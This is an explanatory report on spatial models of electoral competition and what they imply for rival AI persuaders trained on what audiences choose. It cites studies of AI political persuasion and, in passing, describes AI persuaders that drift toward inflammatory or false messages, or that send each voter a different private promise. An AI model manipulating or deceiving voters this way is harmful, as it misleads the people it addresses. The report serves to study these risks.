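# When many AI persuaders compete for one electorate: do their messages drift to extremes?

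## How competition for voters is modelled, and what counts as extreme

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a speech, a leaflet or a reply to a wavering voter in seconds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that, across 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, the leading models shifted political attitudes further than human experts, who included professional canvassers.

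A campaign that can use a language model to write its messages will want to, and so will its opponents. If several rival campaigns each use one in the same election and adjust it toward whatever wins support, their messages might drift over the weeks toward the middle of the electorate or away from it. They might also keep the same policy positions but become nastier or less true.

For nearly a century, economists and political scientists have studied whether competition for votes drives human politicians to extremes, and this report uses terms from their theory. A persuader here is any agent, human or AI, that produces messages to win support from an audience. Its reward is whatever its owners select or train it for: votes, a margin over rivals, a change in attitudes, clicks, shares or money.

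### Three meanings of "extreme"

People use "extreme" in at least three senses, and a message can be extreme in any one of these senses without the other two. For example, an election might be about a state income tax with a top rate of 5%, which the typical voter would leave about where it is.

A position is extreme if it is far from that of the middle voter in its audience. Suppose a candidate promises, "We will abolish the income tax in our first year." That is extreme in an electorate whose middle voter wants to keep the tax, but it might be the middle view at a convention of tax protesters. The promise is extreme even though it is polite and makes no factual claim that anyone could check.

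A second candidate writes: "The parasites in the capital are coming for your paycheck, and we will hold the rate at 5% to stop them." The position is as moderate as possible, since it is exactly what the typical voter wants. But the tone is inflammatory, because the candidate attacks, alarms and sets "us" against "them".

The third candidate takes a moderate position in a calm tone but makes a false claim. The candidate says, "My opponent has voted eleven times to raise the income tax. I would keep it at 5%." The opponent has voted to raise it once.

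The economist Anthony Downs pointed out that persuaders provide only the facts that favour their own side, so they can sway people with a biased selection even when every fact in it is true (Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*). Such a one-sided message does not count as false here, though it may be just as misleading.

The three may occur together. *A computational model of spatial politics* (Campbell and Ackland, 2026) distinguishes the dislike that followers of one party feel for followers of another from the distance between the parties' elites, and cites research across several countries in which the two correlate strongly. But one is still not a measure of the other, so a study that counts angry phrases cannot show that anyone's tax policy moved. Most studies of AI persuaders measure only one or two of the three.

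### Shops, committees and parties

The theory of how competitors choose positions began with a model of shops. In *Stability in Competition*, Hotelling (1929) placed two merchants on a line, which could be a town's main street or a transcontinental railway. Customers are spread evenly along it, each buys the same amount whatever the price, and each pays to carry the goods home. If the first merchant's location is fixed, the second does best to open right beside the first, on the side with more customers. The merchants therefore crowd together, although the public would be better served by shops at the quarter marks, where nobody would have to travel more than a quarter of the line.

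Distance in this argument can stand for any quality on which tastes differ. Hotelling's examples include the sweetness of cider and the platforms of the Republican and Democratic parties. He observed that the Democrats, who had once opposed protective tariffs, were moving to a position almost identical to that of the Republicans. They would not lose committed free-traders, who would still find the Republicans worse, and they stood to gain the voters in between.

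D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that the principle that shops cluster together does not follow from Hotelling's paper, because two neighbouring shops selling the same goods can keep undercutting each other's prices. Candidates charge voters no price, so this objection does not apply to Hotelling's argument about candidates.

The Scottish economist Duncan Black (1948) considered a committee choosing among motions, or an electorate choosing among candidates, and took the options as given: "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions". He supposed that preferences are single-peaked, which means that each voter has a favourite point on the scale and likes an option less the further it lies from that point on either side. Under this assumption, the favourite option of the median voter, who has half the electorate on either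 side, beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. If the rival option is further right, the median voter and everyone to the left form a majority against it, and the same reasoning applies in reverse to a rival further left. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, lists two more conditions for this result: votes are between pairs of options, and anyone may propose anything at any time.

Black's theorem identifies the winning position but doesn't explain why anyone would adopt it. Downs supplied a motive by assuming that parties want office for its income, prestige and power, and make policy only to win votes. On his scale from 0 to 100, with most voters near the middle, parties that start at 25 and 75 both move to 50.

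In the spatial model, voters and candidates are points on a line or in a space, and voters prefer candidates who are nearer to them.

### Two candidates on a line

In a simple example, voters are spread evenly from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, so any stretch of length 0.1 holds 10% of them. Candidate A stands at 0.3 and candidate B at 0.6, and each voter chooses the nearer one. The midpoint between the candidates is 0.45, so A gets the 45% of voters to its left and B wins with the 55% to its right.

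Now let the candidates move in turn, each to the best available spot, in steps no finer than a hundredth.

| Move | A stands at | B stands at | Cut point | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 45% | 55% |
| A moves | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.595 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| B moves | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.585 | 41.5% | 58.5% |
| A moves | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.575 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| (six more moves of the same kind) | | | | | |
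| B moves | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| A moves | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 50% | 50% |

Each candidate in turn moves to whichever side of the other has more voters, which is always the side that contains the middle. The moves stop when both candidates are at 0.5. If A then went back to 0.4, the cut point would fall at 0.45 and A would have 45% again. An equilibrium is a pair of positions like this, from which neither competitor can gain by moving alone. The movement of competitors toward the same position is called convergence.

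The result does not depend on voters being evenly spread. If we measure positions from the median voter, at 0, and place the left candidate at ℓ and the right candidate at r, the left candidate takes everyone below the cut point (ℓ + r)/2. That is more than half the electorate exactly when ℓ + r is above zero, meaning that r is further from the median than ℓ is. So the candidate nearer the median wins, as Börgers, Boghosian and colleagues (2023) prove in *A blue sky bifurcation in the dynamics of political candidates*. Wolf and Meir (2026), in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, state the full result that for any continuous spread of voters, the only equilibria have both candidates at a median.

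How candidates move affects where they end up more than the textbook version suggests. Börgers and colleagues also model candidates who move gradually in whichever direction gains votes and never pass each other. If two such candidates start at 0.3 and 0.6 in the example above and move at the same speed, they meet at 0.45 and stay there, close to each other but short of the median. To reach 0.5, one has to jump over the other. Downs ruled out such jumps because voters would see a party that made one as unreliable. That risk may do less to constrain a language model that writes a new message every morning, unless voters keep track of what it wrote before.

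Candidates can also end up near the centre through blind trial and selection, without understanding any of this. In Campbell and Ackland's simulation, each party tries a small random change of position and keeps it if it brings more votes. Occasionally it also keeps a change that loses votes, which stops it from getting stuck. Two parties on a line still end up close to the centre, and Campbell and Ackland attribute the small remaining gap to the random moves themselves.

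### What the result rests on

The argument so far has used five assumptions.

1. There are only two competitors.
2. Everyone votes. The voter at 0.05 still turns out for the left candidate after that candidate has moved to 0.5. If such voters stay home because even the nearest candidate is too far away, which political scientists call alienation, then the move inward has a cost.
3. Opinion lies on one line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's conclusion does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one dimension. What they could prove there is weaker: under certain conditions, the average voter's favourite position is unbeatable if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. The practical damage may be smaller than that sounds, at least for two parties. On a plane with evenly spread voters, running from −1 to 1 each way, Campbell and Ackland's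 two parties settled at an average distance of 0.02 from the centre.
4. Each competitor has one public message. A persuader that promises 0.2 to voters on the left and 0.8 to voters on the right, out of each other's hearing, does not occupy a point at all.
5. Votes are the only reward. While everyone votes, it makes no difference whether a candidate pursues vote share, the margin of victory or the chance of winning, because the three coincide; Wolf and Meir show that they come apart once people can abstain. Clicks and donations are another matter even with full turnout, since nobody has to hand them out one per person.

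*Downs and Two-Party Convergence* (Grofman, 2004) lists fifteen assumptions behind the median result, in which two competitors converge on the median voter's position. They include a single round of voting, voters who judge each candidate's position accurately, and candidates who look no further than the next election. Grofman argues that breaking almost any one of them is likely to produce some divergence, meaning that the two competitors settle at different positions. The median result is therefore useful mainly as a benchmark for working out which assumption failed when real competitors diverge.

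The model also assumes that voters on the line respond only to distance, so an insult or an invented statistic cannot win anyone over. Downs wrote that in a world of perfect knowledge no citizen can influence another's vote, and that persuaders become effective only when voters are unsure of the facts. The median result therefore predicts only the candidates' positions, not whether two candidates at 0.5 will be civil or honest. They might even be uncivil or dishonest because they have no policy difference left to campaign on.

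### Training a language model on what an audience picks

Developers can train a language model through a process that closely resembles Campbell and Ackland's rule of trial and selection. The model writes several messages for the same purpose, and an audience picks the one it prefers. The developers discard the rest and fine-tune the model on the winners, which means training it further on those examples so that it becomes more likely to write similar messages. They can then repeat the process.

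El and Zou (2025) modelled competition for voters in *Moloch's Bargain*. Their language models received a real candidate's biography and wrote two campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters gave their thoughts on both statements and chose one. Each voter was a call to another language model that had been given a persona. The competing models were then trained on the statement that the majority chose and the reasoning written before it. In a second version, they were also trained to predict the voters' thoughts on each statement.

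The same idea works with human audiences, though findings differ on which step adds the most persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With open-source models this added 2.32 percentage points of attitude change, while fine-tuning on the 9,000 most persuasive earlier dialogues added only 0.26, which could be chance. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), by contrast, fine-tuning on persuasive text raised attitude change by 73% over a model trained only on conspiracy material. A later stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses may have had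 little left to add, perhaps because the pairs came from the same data.

Such a loop also produces the median result on the line from 0 to 1. Suppose a model drafts two statements for one candidate, at 0.3 and at 0.4. Voters who choose by distance prefer the second by 65 to 35, so the developers train the model on that statement, and the next drafts fall around 0.4. Over repeated rounds the drafts approach 0.5, even though the model faces no rival and is never given the median as a target.

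That holds only if the audience chooses drafts by their distance from its own views and the drafts differ in position. When two drafts take the same position and the angrier one wins more votes, the loop selects for anger just as efficiently. Campaigns will often fix the position in advance, leaving little but tone to select. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments argued for an assigned stance, and El and Zou's started from a candidate's biography, which narrows the choice of policy without settling it. Neither team measured whether positions moved. El and Zou checked their models' statements for populist rhetoric and disinformation, and Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The spatial model bears most directly on a persuader that is instructed to win and whose owners do not much mind what it promises.

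## Two competitors: when they meet in the middle and when they part

Downs knew that his result depended on everyone voting. In a passage the economist Valasek quotes, he wrote that two parties stay apart only because of "the refusal of extremist voters to support either party" once the two look alike. If such voters can stay home, a candidate who moves to the middle wins some votes but loses others.

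### Voters who can stay at home

In Wolf and Meir's model, a voter turns out if her benefit from voting is at least as large as the trouble it takes. Her benefit is how much closer she is to her own candidate than to the rival. For example, a voter at 0.2, with candidates at 0.3 and 0.8, is 0.1 away from one and 0.6 away from the other, so her benefit is 0.5. The trouble of voting, such as registration, travel and lost time, varies randomly from person to person, regardless of their opinions.

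Suppose candidate A stands at c₁ and candidate B stands a distance D to the right, at c₂. Everyone to the left of A has the same benefit, D. The benefit shrinks between A and the midpoint, where it reaches zero.

If A takes a small step toward B, voters between A and the midpoint have a little more reason to turn out for A, while those on A's flank have a little less because the candidates have become more alike. The step gains votes if it brings out more people in the middle than it loses on the flank. Wolf and Meir prove that, for any continuous spread of voters and costs, those two numbers are equal for each candidate at an equilibrium.

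The simplest case has both opinions and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a benefit of 0.5 brings out half of the people who have it. A's flank has length c₁ and turns out at rate D, which yields c₁D votes. The stretch from A to the midpoint has length D/2, and turnout along it falls evenly from D to zero, which yields another D²/4. So

A's votes = c₁D + D²/4, and B's votes = (1 − c₂)D + D²/4.

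A small step inward by A gains votes in proportion to D/2, the length of the inner stretch, and loses votes in proportion to c₁, the length of the flank. A's best position is where these are equal, so c₁ = D/2, or c₁ = c₂/3. Similarly, B's best distance from the right end is a third of A's distance from that end. Both conditions hold only when A is at 1/4 and B is at 3/4. Each candidate then gets 18.75% of the electorate, for a total turnout of 37.5%. A can't do better by moving past B, because it would get at most about 2% there.

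If the candidates start at 0.30 and 0.60, as in the earlier table, and take turns moving to their best positions, they now move apart.

| Move | A stands at | B stands at | A's votes | B's votes | Stay home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.600 | 11.3% | 14.3% | 74.5% |
| A moves | 0.200 | 0.600 | 12.0% | 20.0% | 68.0% |
| B moves | 0.200 | 0.733 | 17.8% | 21.3% | 60.9% |
| A moves | 0.244 | 0.733 | 17.9% | 19.0% | 63.1% |
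| B moves | 0.244 | 0.748 | 18.7% | 19.0% | 62.3% |
| Equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.750 | 18.75% | 18.75% | 62.5% |

Wolf and Meir show that if costs are evenly spread, every equilibrium has exactly half the electorate between the two candidates, even when voters are not evenly spread. If opinion is also symmetric and not too uneven, there is an equilibrium at the quarter marks, with a quarter of the voters on the outer side of each candidate. Candidates therefore stand further apart when more voters are near the ends, whereas in the textbook model the distribution of voters doesn't affect the distance between them. In every equilibrium, both candidates stay strictly inside the range of voter opinion.

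### Own votes or a lead over the rival

A's first move in the table raised A's own vote by less than one point and B's by almost six, because a competitor that moves away from its rival gives the rival's supporters, as well as its own, a reason to vote.

So it matters whether candidates want to maximise their votes or to win. Suppose they stand at 0.25 and 0.75, and A moves in to 0.45. A's vote falls from 18.75% to 15.75%, which is a mistake if A is maximising votes. But B's vote falls to 9.75%, so A wins by six points.

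When the reward is the margin over the rival, A's payoff is the difference between the two formulas above, (c₂ − c₁)(c₁ + c₂ − 1), which equals c₁(1 − c₁) − c₂(1 − c₂). A controls only the first term, which is largest at c₁ = 1/2, so A should stand there whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both return to the middle. Wolf and Meir prove that candidates who maximise the margin meet at the median for every spread of voters and costs that their model allows.

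The two rewards lead to different positions because a candidate's vote depends only on the voters on its side of the midpoint, while its margin depends on the whole electorate. With voting costs spread evenly, a candidate's vote equals the total benefit to the voters on its side, which is largest when it stands in the middle of its own half, at 0.25. The margin is the sum, over all voters, of how much nearer A is than B, and it is largest when A stands in the middle of the whole line. When both candidates stand there, the model, taken literally, predicts that nobody votes, because identical candidates give no one a benefit, though real voters also turn out from habit or duty.

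Between the two rewards lies a continuous path. Let A's payoff be A's own votes minus β times B's, so that β = 0 means votes alone and β = 1 means the margin. A small step inward changes A's own votes in proportion to D/2 − c₁, as before. It also costs B votes in proportion to 1 − c₂ + D/2, since everyone on B's side now sees less difference between the candidates. At A's best position the two effects cancel:

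D/2 − c₁ + β(1 − c₂ + D/2) = 0.

By symmetry, c₁ and 1 − c₂ both equal (1 − D)/2 at the equilibrium. Substituting gives a gap of D = (1 − β)/2, which agrees with Wolf and Meir's formula. The gap shrinks linearly from 1/2 to zero as β rises from 0 to 1. At β = 1/2, the candidates are at 0.375 and 0.625.

The developers of an AI persuader make this choice when they decide what to reward in training. Rewarding it for the number of supporters it signs up sets β to zero, and rewarding it for its lead over a rival sets β to one. When every member of the audience has to pick one of two messages, as El and Zou's simulated voters did, β makes no difference, because each vote gained is a vote the rival loses. Abstention cannot push the models apart in such a test.

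### Responsive voters and alienated voters

In Wolf and Meir's model, low turnout does not produce extreme candidates. If half the electorate never votes, regardless of their opinions, each candidate gets half as many votes as before whatever positions the candidates take, so the best positions stay the same.

What separates the candidates is how strongly turnout responds when more is at stake. Let K(t) be the share of people who vote when their benefit is t, and k(t) the rate at which that share rises with t. The ratio k/K is then the proportional increase in turnout for a small increase in the stakes. With evenly spread voters, the equilibrium gap solves

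k(D)/K(D) = 1/(1 − D).

When costs are evenly spread, the left side is 1/D, which gives the gap of 1/2 found above. If K(t) = t³, so that most people need a large difference between the candidates before they vote, the gap is 3/4 and turnout is 18.5%. If K(t) = √t, the gap is 1/3 and turnout is 51%.

In those two cases a wide gap and low turnout go together, but Wolf and Meir give a counterexample in which half of the electorate never votes and the other half consists mainly of committed people with low voting costs. Compared with the evenly spread case, turnout falls from 37.5% to 26.9%, yet the gap narrows from 0.50 to 0.42. Committed supporters vote anyway, so a candidate gains little by moving outward to please them. Wolf and Meir also note that their model may understate the separation if people with strong views are easier to mobilise, because voting costs in the model are independent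 of opinions.

Alienation is a stronger force. So far, voters have cared only about how much closer one candidate is than the other. With A at 0.25 and its rival at 0.75, a voter at 0 and a voter at 0.25 both had a benefit of 0.5. Wolf and Meir add alienation by subtracting from each voter's benefit α times the distance to her own candidate. With α = 1, the voter at 0.25 still has a benefit of 0.5, but the voter at 0 has only 0.25. Among the voters on A's outer flank, the most extreme are now the first to stay home, and A can bring them back by moving toward them.

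When voters and costs are spread evenly and candidates maximise votes, the gap between the candidates is (2 + α)/(4 + α). At α = 1 they stand at 0.2 and 0.8, and 32% of the electorate votes. As α grows, the candidates approach the two ends of the line and turnout falls toward zero. Raising α widens the gap much less when most voters are near the centre. In one such electorate, raising it from 2 to 4 widened the gap only from 0.238 to 0.250.

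When voters can become alienated, candidates rewarded for their margin still move toward each other but no longer meet, as Wolf and Meir's formula for evenly spread voters shows.

| Weight β on the rival's votes | Gap without alienation | Gap with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own votes only) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 1 (margin only) | 0 | anything from 0 to 0.33 |

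In the last cell, both candidates can stand anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and every such pair of positions produces a tie. If they also care even slightly about their own vote totals, they end up at 1/3 and 2/3, the widest of these pairs. So a reward based almost entirely on winning does not guarantee positions near the median.

The median also stops being an equilibrium for candidates who maximise the margin if alienated voters are scarcer at the centre than on either side of it. For two electorates heavily weighted toward the ends, Wolf and Meir prove with a computer-assisted calculation that no stable pair of positions exists at α = 1. Whatever position one candidate takes, the other can beat it. If owners retrained two persuaders every week against each other's latest messages, the persuaders might never settle, though nothing in the model would take them outside the audience's range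 of positions.

### Voters who weigh their chance of deciding the election

Voters in Wolf and Meir's model act as if their own vote decides the result. *The pure theory of large two-candidate elections* (Ledyard, 1984) also gives voters private costs, but its voters multiply the benefit by the probability that their vote will be decisive. According to Wolf and Meir, the candidates in Ledyard's model converge on the platform that maximises the voters' total welfare, and nobody votes because the platforms are identical.

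*Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (2012) reaches a related conclusion about large elections in which voting is voluntary and takes time and effort. The option with the greater total welfare wins a majority of the votes cast. A minority that cares a great deal can outvote a larger group that hardly cares, because its members are more likely to vote.

Convergence of this kind need not be moderate. Suppose 70% of voters want a policy of 0.4 and 30% want 1. The median is 0.4, but if a voter's displeasure grows with the square of the distance between the policy and the one they want, total welfare is greatest at the average, 0.58. Two candidates who both took that position would agree completely but be well to the right of what most voters want.

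Voters in a national election are unlikely to reason this way. Among millions, the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that hardly anyone who found voting a real burden would go to the polls. It is therefore more plausible that voters act as if their vote were decisive, but this does not settle whether candidates diverge. In Wolf and Meir's model, candidates facing such voters converge on the median when they maximise the margin and nobody is alienated. What candidates maximise seems to matter at least as much as how voters calculate. Wolf and Meir also point out that when voters are evenly spread, multiplying every benefit by the same fixed probability would change nothing. Only a probability that shifts as the candidates move could make a difference.

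### Candidates who want a policy and are unsure of the voters

Candidates can also diverge when everyone votes, but caring about policy is not enough to separate them. The economist Donald Wittman and the political scientist Randall Calvert studied candidates who care which policy wins as well as who takes office. Suppose A would like a policy of 0 and B a policy of 1, and both know that the median voter is at 0.5. If B stands at 0.6, A can win from 0.41 and get a policy much closer to 0. B can then win by moving to 0.58, and so on until both are at 0.5. Neither likes that policy best, but if either stands anywhere else, the rival can win with one that candidate likes even less.

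The result changes if the candidates don't know exactly where the median voter is. Suppose the median is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Moving a little further out now lowers a candidate's chance of winning instead of guaranteeing a loss, and a win brings a policy the candidate prefers. With A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, each wins half the time. If A moved in to 0.5, its chance of winning would rise to 75%, but a win would improve the policy by only 0.1 over B's, instead of 0.2. The expected improvement would fall from 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. Moving out to 0.3 would also reduce it to 0.075. So A stays at 0.4 and, by symmetry, B stays at 0.6.

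In this example, the gap between the candidates equals the width of their uncertainty about the voters, until the candidates reach the policies they prefer. They never go beyond those policies, because that would lower both the chance of winning and the value of a win. They can therefore leave the range of voters' views only if their preferred policies lie outside it. A candidate with extreme views who is very unsure of the voters may take a position that no voter holds.

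Both ingredients are necessary. Candidates who want only office will converge even when they are unsure of the voters, because each takes the position that is their best guess of the median. McMurray (2017) notes that this prediction has proved so robust that the economist John Roemer called it a "tyranny". In an earlier model by McMurray, voters all want the same outcome but have different information about how to get it. Platforms in that model also converge when candidates compete for office and diverge when they care about policy.

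A later paper, *Polarization and pandering in common interest elections*, weakens even that conclusion. Voters again share a goal, and a large electorate tends to choose the better platform, even if it is the more extreme one. A centrist position therefore gives only a small advantage, and candidates stay well apart even though they very much want to win. This depends on voters collectively being good judges of policy.

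The same mechanism applies to a language model if a campaign rewards it both for winning votes and for staying close to the party's programme, even if the model has no policy preferences of its own. Better information about voters would then bring the candidates' positions closer together, because the candidates would have less uncertainty to exploit.

### Messages that mainly one's own supporters hear

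A campaign that sends messages directly to selected voters faces different conditions from a candidate speaking in public. *Strategic Extremism* (Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro, 2005) models two parties, each of whose supporters are more likely than other people to hear its promises. The parties have no policy preferences and seek only to maximise their vote margin, and voters may stay home. If supporters were no more likely than others to hear a party's promises, both parties would take the median voter's position.

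Suppose both parties stand in the middle, and the right-wing party moves a little to the right. Its supporters hear of the move, like it on average and turn out in greater numbers. Most left-wing voters never hear of it, so it does not alarm them into voting. The right-wing party's margin therefore grows. The party stops moving when a further step would lose it as much support among its moderates as it would gain among its more extreme supporters.

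Glaeser and colleagues give a formula for the case in which voters join the party they prefer. The party's distance from the median is the average supporter's distance from the median, multiplied by

(h − g)/(h + g),

where h is the share of its own supporters who hear the message and g the share of everyone else. With voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average supporter on each side is 0.25 from the median. If 60% of supporters and 40% of others hear each message, the parties stand at 0.45 and 0.55. If the shares are 90% and 10%, they stand at 0.30 and 0.70. If nobody outside the party hears anything, they stand at 0.25 and 0.75, exactly where their average supporters are. However private the channel, the parties go no further than that.

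Wolf and Meir's candidates who maximise their own votes also take those positions. A message that the other side cannot hear cannot change that side's turnout, so it changes the margin only through the party's own vote. A private channel therefore removes the moderating effect of rewarding an AI persuader for its lead over the rival.

This works without deceiving anyone, since in equilibrium all voters correctly expect where both parties stand. A party still can't gain by returning to the centre, because its own supporters would notice the move and the people it hoped to win over would not. Glaeser and colleagues find that each party would be better off giving up its private channel, which would make a promise to stay in the centre believable.

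The separation shrinks if more people always vote, because a party then gains less from exciting its supporters. It also shrinks if the press quickly reports what parties tell their own side. The size of the group a party can reach privately matters too, because a very small group is not worth pleasing and a very large one is too similar to the whole electorate. If the electorate's views are evenly spread and members are one and a half times as likely as non-members to hear the message, the party is most extreme when the group is 45% of the population. Glaeser and colleagues tested this with churches and found that religion predicted right-wing views best in countries where around half the population attended regularly.

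Glaeser and colleagues also suggest a way to distinguish strategy from conviction. A party that is extreme for strategic reasons should sound more extreme than it governs, and a party that hides its convictions to win votes should sound more moderate than it governs. In the United States from 1970 to 2000, the abortion rate was almost the same under presidents of either party, although the platforms came to differ sharply on abortion. The platforms sounded similar on taxes, but federal revenue as a share of national income was about one percentage point higher under Democrats. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because many things besides the president affect abortion rates and revenue.

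Their example of a private channel is a closed rally for Christian conservatives during the 2004 Republican convention, where a senator set out an agenda notably different from the televised one. A language model can also send private messages that differ from the public one, tailored to one voter at a time, and the outcome then depends largely on how often such messages leak.

But the parties in Glaeser and colleagues' model still have a single platform, which only some people hear. A persuader that could write a separate promise to every voter, with no leaks, would do best to offer each voter exactly what that voter wants. Its messages would then vary as much as the voters' views, with no common position, and none would fall outside the range of those views. An observer who saw only the messages sent to voters on the far right would think the persuader was an extremist.

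### Sellers of news who gain by being unlike their rival

In all the models with voters so far, only a candidate who personally wants something extreme takes a position outside the audience's range of views. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) describes two sellers who do so purely for profit.

In this model, newspapers receive the same facts and slant them by leaving some out. Readers dislike news that contradicts their beliefs, but they also dislike slant in itself. Each newspaper first chooses a belief to slant toward and then sets its price.

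If all readers share the same belief, two competing newspapers slant toward it exactly as far as a single newspaper would, and competition only lowers the price. If readers' beliefs differ, a single newspaper that wants to keep all of them slants toward the average belief. Two newspapers split the market, and each aims at a point 1.5 times as far from the centre as the most extreme reader on its side. With beliefs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the newspapers aim at −1.5 and 1.5.

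They do this to avoid a price war like those between neighbouring shops. When the papers are far apart, each can charge more. In an example where readers weigh the two dislikes equally, a paper at −1.5 sells to half the readers at a price of 3. If it moved to −1, its share would rise to 54%, but the price it could charge would fall to about 2.7, and it would earn slightly less.

Each paper prints news that is less extreme than the slant it aims for, because it still reports some of the inconvenient facts. In the same example, when the facts favour neither side, the papers publish news at −0.75 and 0.75, inside the range of readers' beliefs. By Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, the news would fall outside that range only if readers minded contradiction more than twice as much as slant. Neither paper has to print anything false, and a reader who reads both can recover the missing facts.

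The result depends on fairly strong assumptions, including that readers value news enough to keep buying a paper that is far from their own views. If they value it less, the papers move closer together and may aim inside the readers' range. A single owner of both papers would have no reason to aim outside that range, since there would be no rival to undercut.

Most importantly, the model assumes that competitors charge a price. Voters pay candidates nothing, so two campaigns cannot soften a price war by moving apart. A free chatbot or an ad-funded social network does not fit the model directly either. The model applies best to AI commentators that compete for paying subscribers, where a second competitor could make the first one more extreme.

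## Three or more competitors: clustering, splitting and spreading out

Two candidates can share the middle of the line because each keeps the voters on one side of it, but a third candidate between them has neither side. Suppose voters are evenly spread and all of them vote. With A at 0.49, B at 0.50 and C at 0.51, everyone to the left of 0.495 votes for A, everyone to the right of 0.505 votes for C, and B gets 1%. A flanked candidate, meaning one with a rival on each side, gets exactly half of the voters between its two neighbours, wherever it stands between them.

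B's best reply is to jump over C. At 0.52 B wins 48.5%, and C, now between two rivals, gets only 1.5%. C then jumps to 0.48, which leaves A in the middle, and the jumps continue, each a little further out. Jumping stops helping once the outer two candidates are at 1/4 and 3/4, because the middle candidate already has 25% and could get no more by jumping outside them. But then the outer candidates gain by moving back toward the center. If the third candidate is at 0.5, the one at 0.25 has 37.5% and could get almost 50% by moving next to the third.

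### Three candidates never settle

Three candidates who maximise votes have no equilibrium in fixed positions, but they do have one in which they choose positions at random. According to *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (2026), Shaked showed in 1982 that in that equilibrium each candidate picks a point between 1/4 and 3/4, with every point equally likely.

The instability is large. *Nearly Tight Bounds on Approximate Equilibria in Spatial Competition on the Line* (Bhaskar and Pyne, 2024) proves that for any continuous spread of voters and any positions of three candidates, at least one candidate could gain a twelfth of all votes, about 8%, by moving.

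1. The middle candidate's votes on its left cannot exceed g, because the left candidate could take them all by moving up beside it. The same holds on the right, so the middle candidate has at most 2g.
2. The middle candidate could jump to just outside or just inside either rival. Those four spots would bring it four different groups of voters, which together make up the whole electorate.
3. None of the four groups can exceed 3g, or the jump would gain more than g. So the electorate is at most 12g, and g is at least 1/12.

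For some electorates the figure is 1/6. With m candidates, Bhaskar and Pyne show that some arrangement always limits the possible gain to 1/(m + 1) of the vote, and they conclude that contests become more stable as the number of candidates grows. This limit does shrink as candidates are added, but their incentives may not weaken. Among 99 candidates the average share is about 1%, so gaining another 1% of the vote would double an average candidate's share.

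*Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* shows that stability can return when three parties seek bargaining power after the election instead of votes. In its model, only parties with similar enough positions can deal with each other directly. If all three can do so and none has a majority, each has a third of the power regardless of its vote share. One party can then stay in the middle with the other two at equal distances on either side, and none gains by moving. The outer two must stay close enough to deal with each other directly.

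### Larger fields

For four or more candidates, fixed equilibria sometimes exist, with the candidates spread out. The political scientist Gary Cox studied candidates who care about finishing ahead of their rivals. *Replicating Electoral Success* (Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with evenly spread voters, he found no equilibrium for any odd number of candidates from three up, and exactly one for any even number k. In that equilibrium, two candidates stand at each of the points 1/k, 3/k and so on up to (k − 1)/k. Four candidates stand in pairs at 1/4 and 3/4, and six at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6.

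As with two candidates, the outcome depends on whether candidates want more votes or a bigger lead over their rivals. Suppose five candidates stand at 1/6, 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 and 5/6. The middle candidate gets a third of the vote and the others get a sixth each, and none can increase its own vote by moving. But one of the pair at 1/6 can move to 1/3, keep its sixth, and cut the leader's share from 1/3 to 1/4. The arrangement is therefore stable if candidates care only about their own votes, but not if they care about the gap to the leader.

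These results also depend on an assumption that has little to do with politics, which is how candidates at the same point divide the voters nearest to it. Cox assumed that they split those voters equally. Tomlinson and colleagues assume instead that one candidate, chosen at random, gets all of those voters to the left of the point and another gets all of those to the right, as would happen if the candidates' positions differed very slightly. Any number of candidates can then be in equilibrium with all of them at 0.5, because a candidate who moves away is sure to lose to whoever gets the opposite half of the voters.

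Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on how voter opinion is distributed. Eaton and Lipsey showed that four or more candidates have no equilibrium if they number more than twice the peaks in voter opinion. An electorate with a single peak in the middle therefore has no equilibrium with more than two candidates. Bhaskar and Pyne (2024), in *Equilibrium Computation in the Hotelling-Downs Model of Spatial Competition*, found an error in Eaton and Lipsey's separate list of conditions meant to guarantee an equilibrium.

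The outcome is clearer with very many competitors. According to *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2026), the random equilibrium approaches the audience's distribution as the number of competitors grows. If a tenth of the audience is to the left of 0.1, about a tenth of the competitors will be there too. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) reaches a similar result for fixed positions when candidates far outnumber voters, with at least one candidate at every voter's favourite point. In ordinary elections, as that paper notes, voters outnumber candidates. Cheap AI accounts could bring a small online community closer to the paper's case than any election has come.

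### How the voting rule pulls candidates in or pushes them out

So far each voter has named one favourite, and the candidate with the most votes has won. Cox (1990), in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems*, found that giving each voter more votes, making voters use all of them, and electing fewer members per district each pull candidates toward the centre, at least where voters cannot give one candidate several votes.

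The more seats a district has, the smaller the share of the vote a candidate needs to win. To be sure of winning, a candidate needs more than half the vote in a district with one seat, but just over a quarter in a district with three seats and one vote per person. So a candidate in a district with several seats can win by appealing to a narrow band of opinion, as Cox explained in *Electoral Institutions and Political Competition* (2008).

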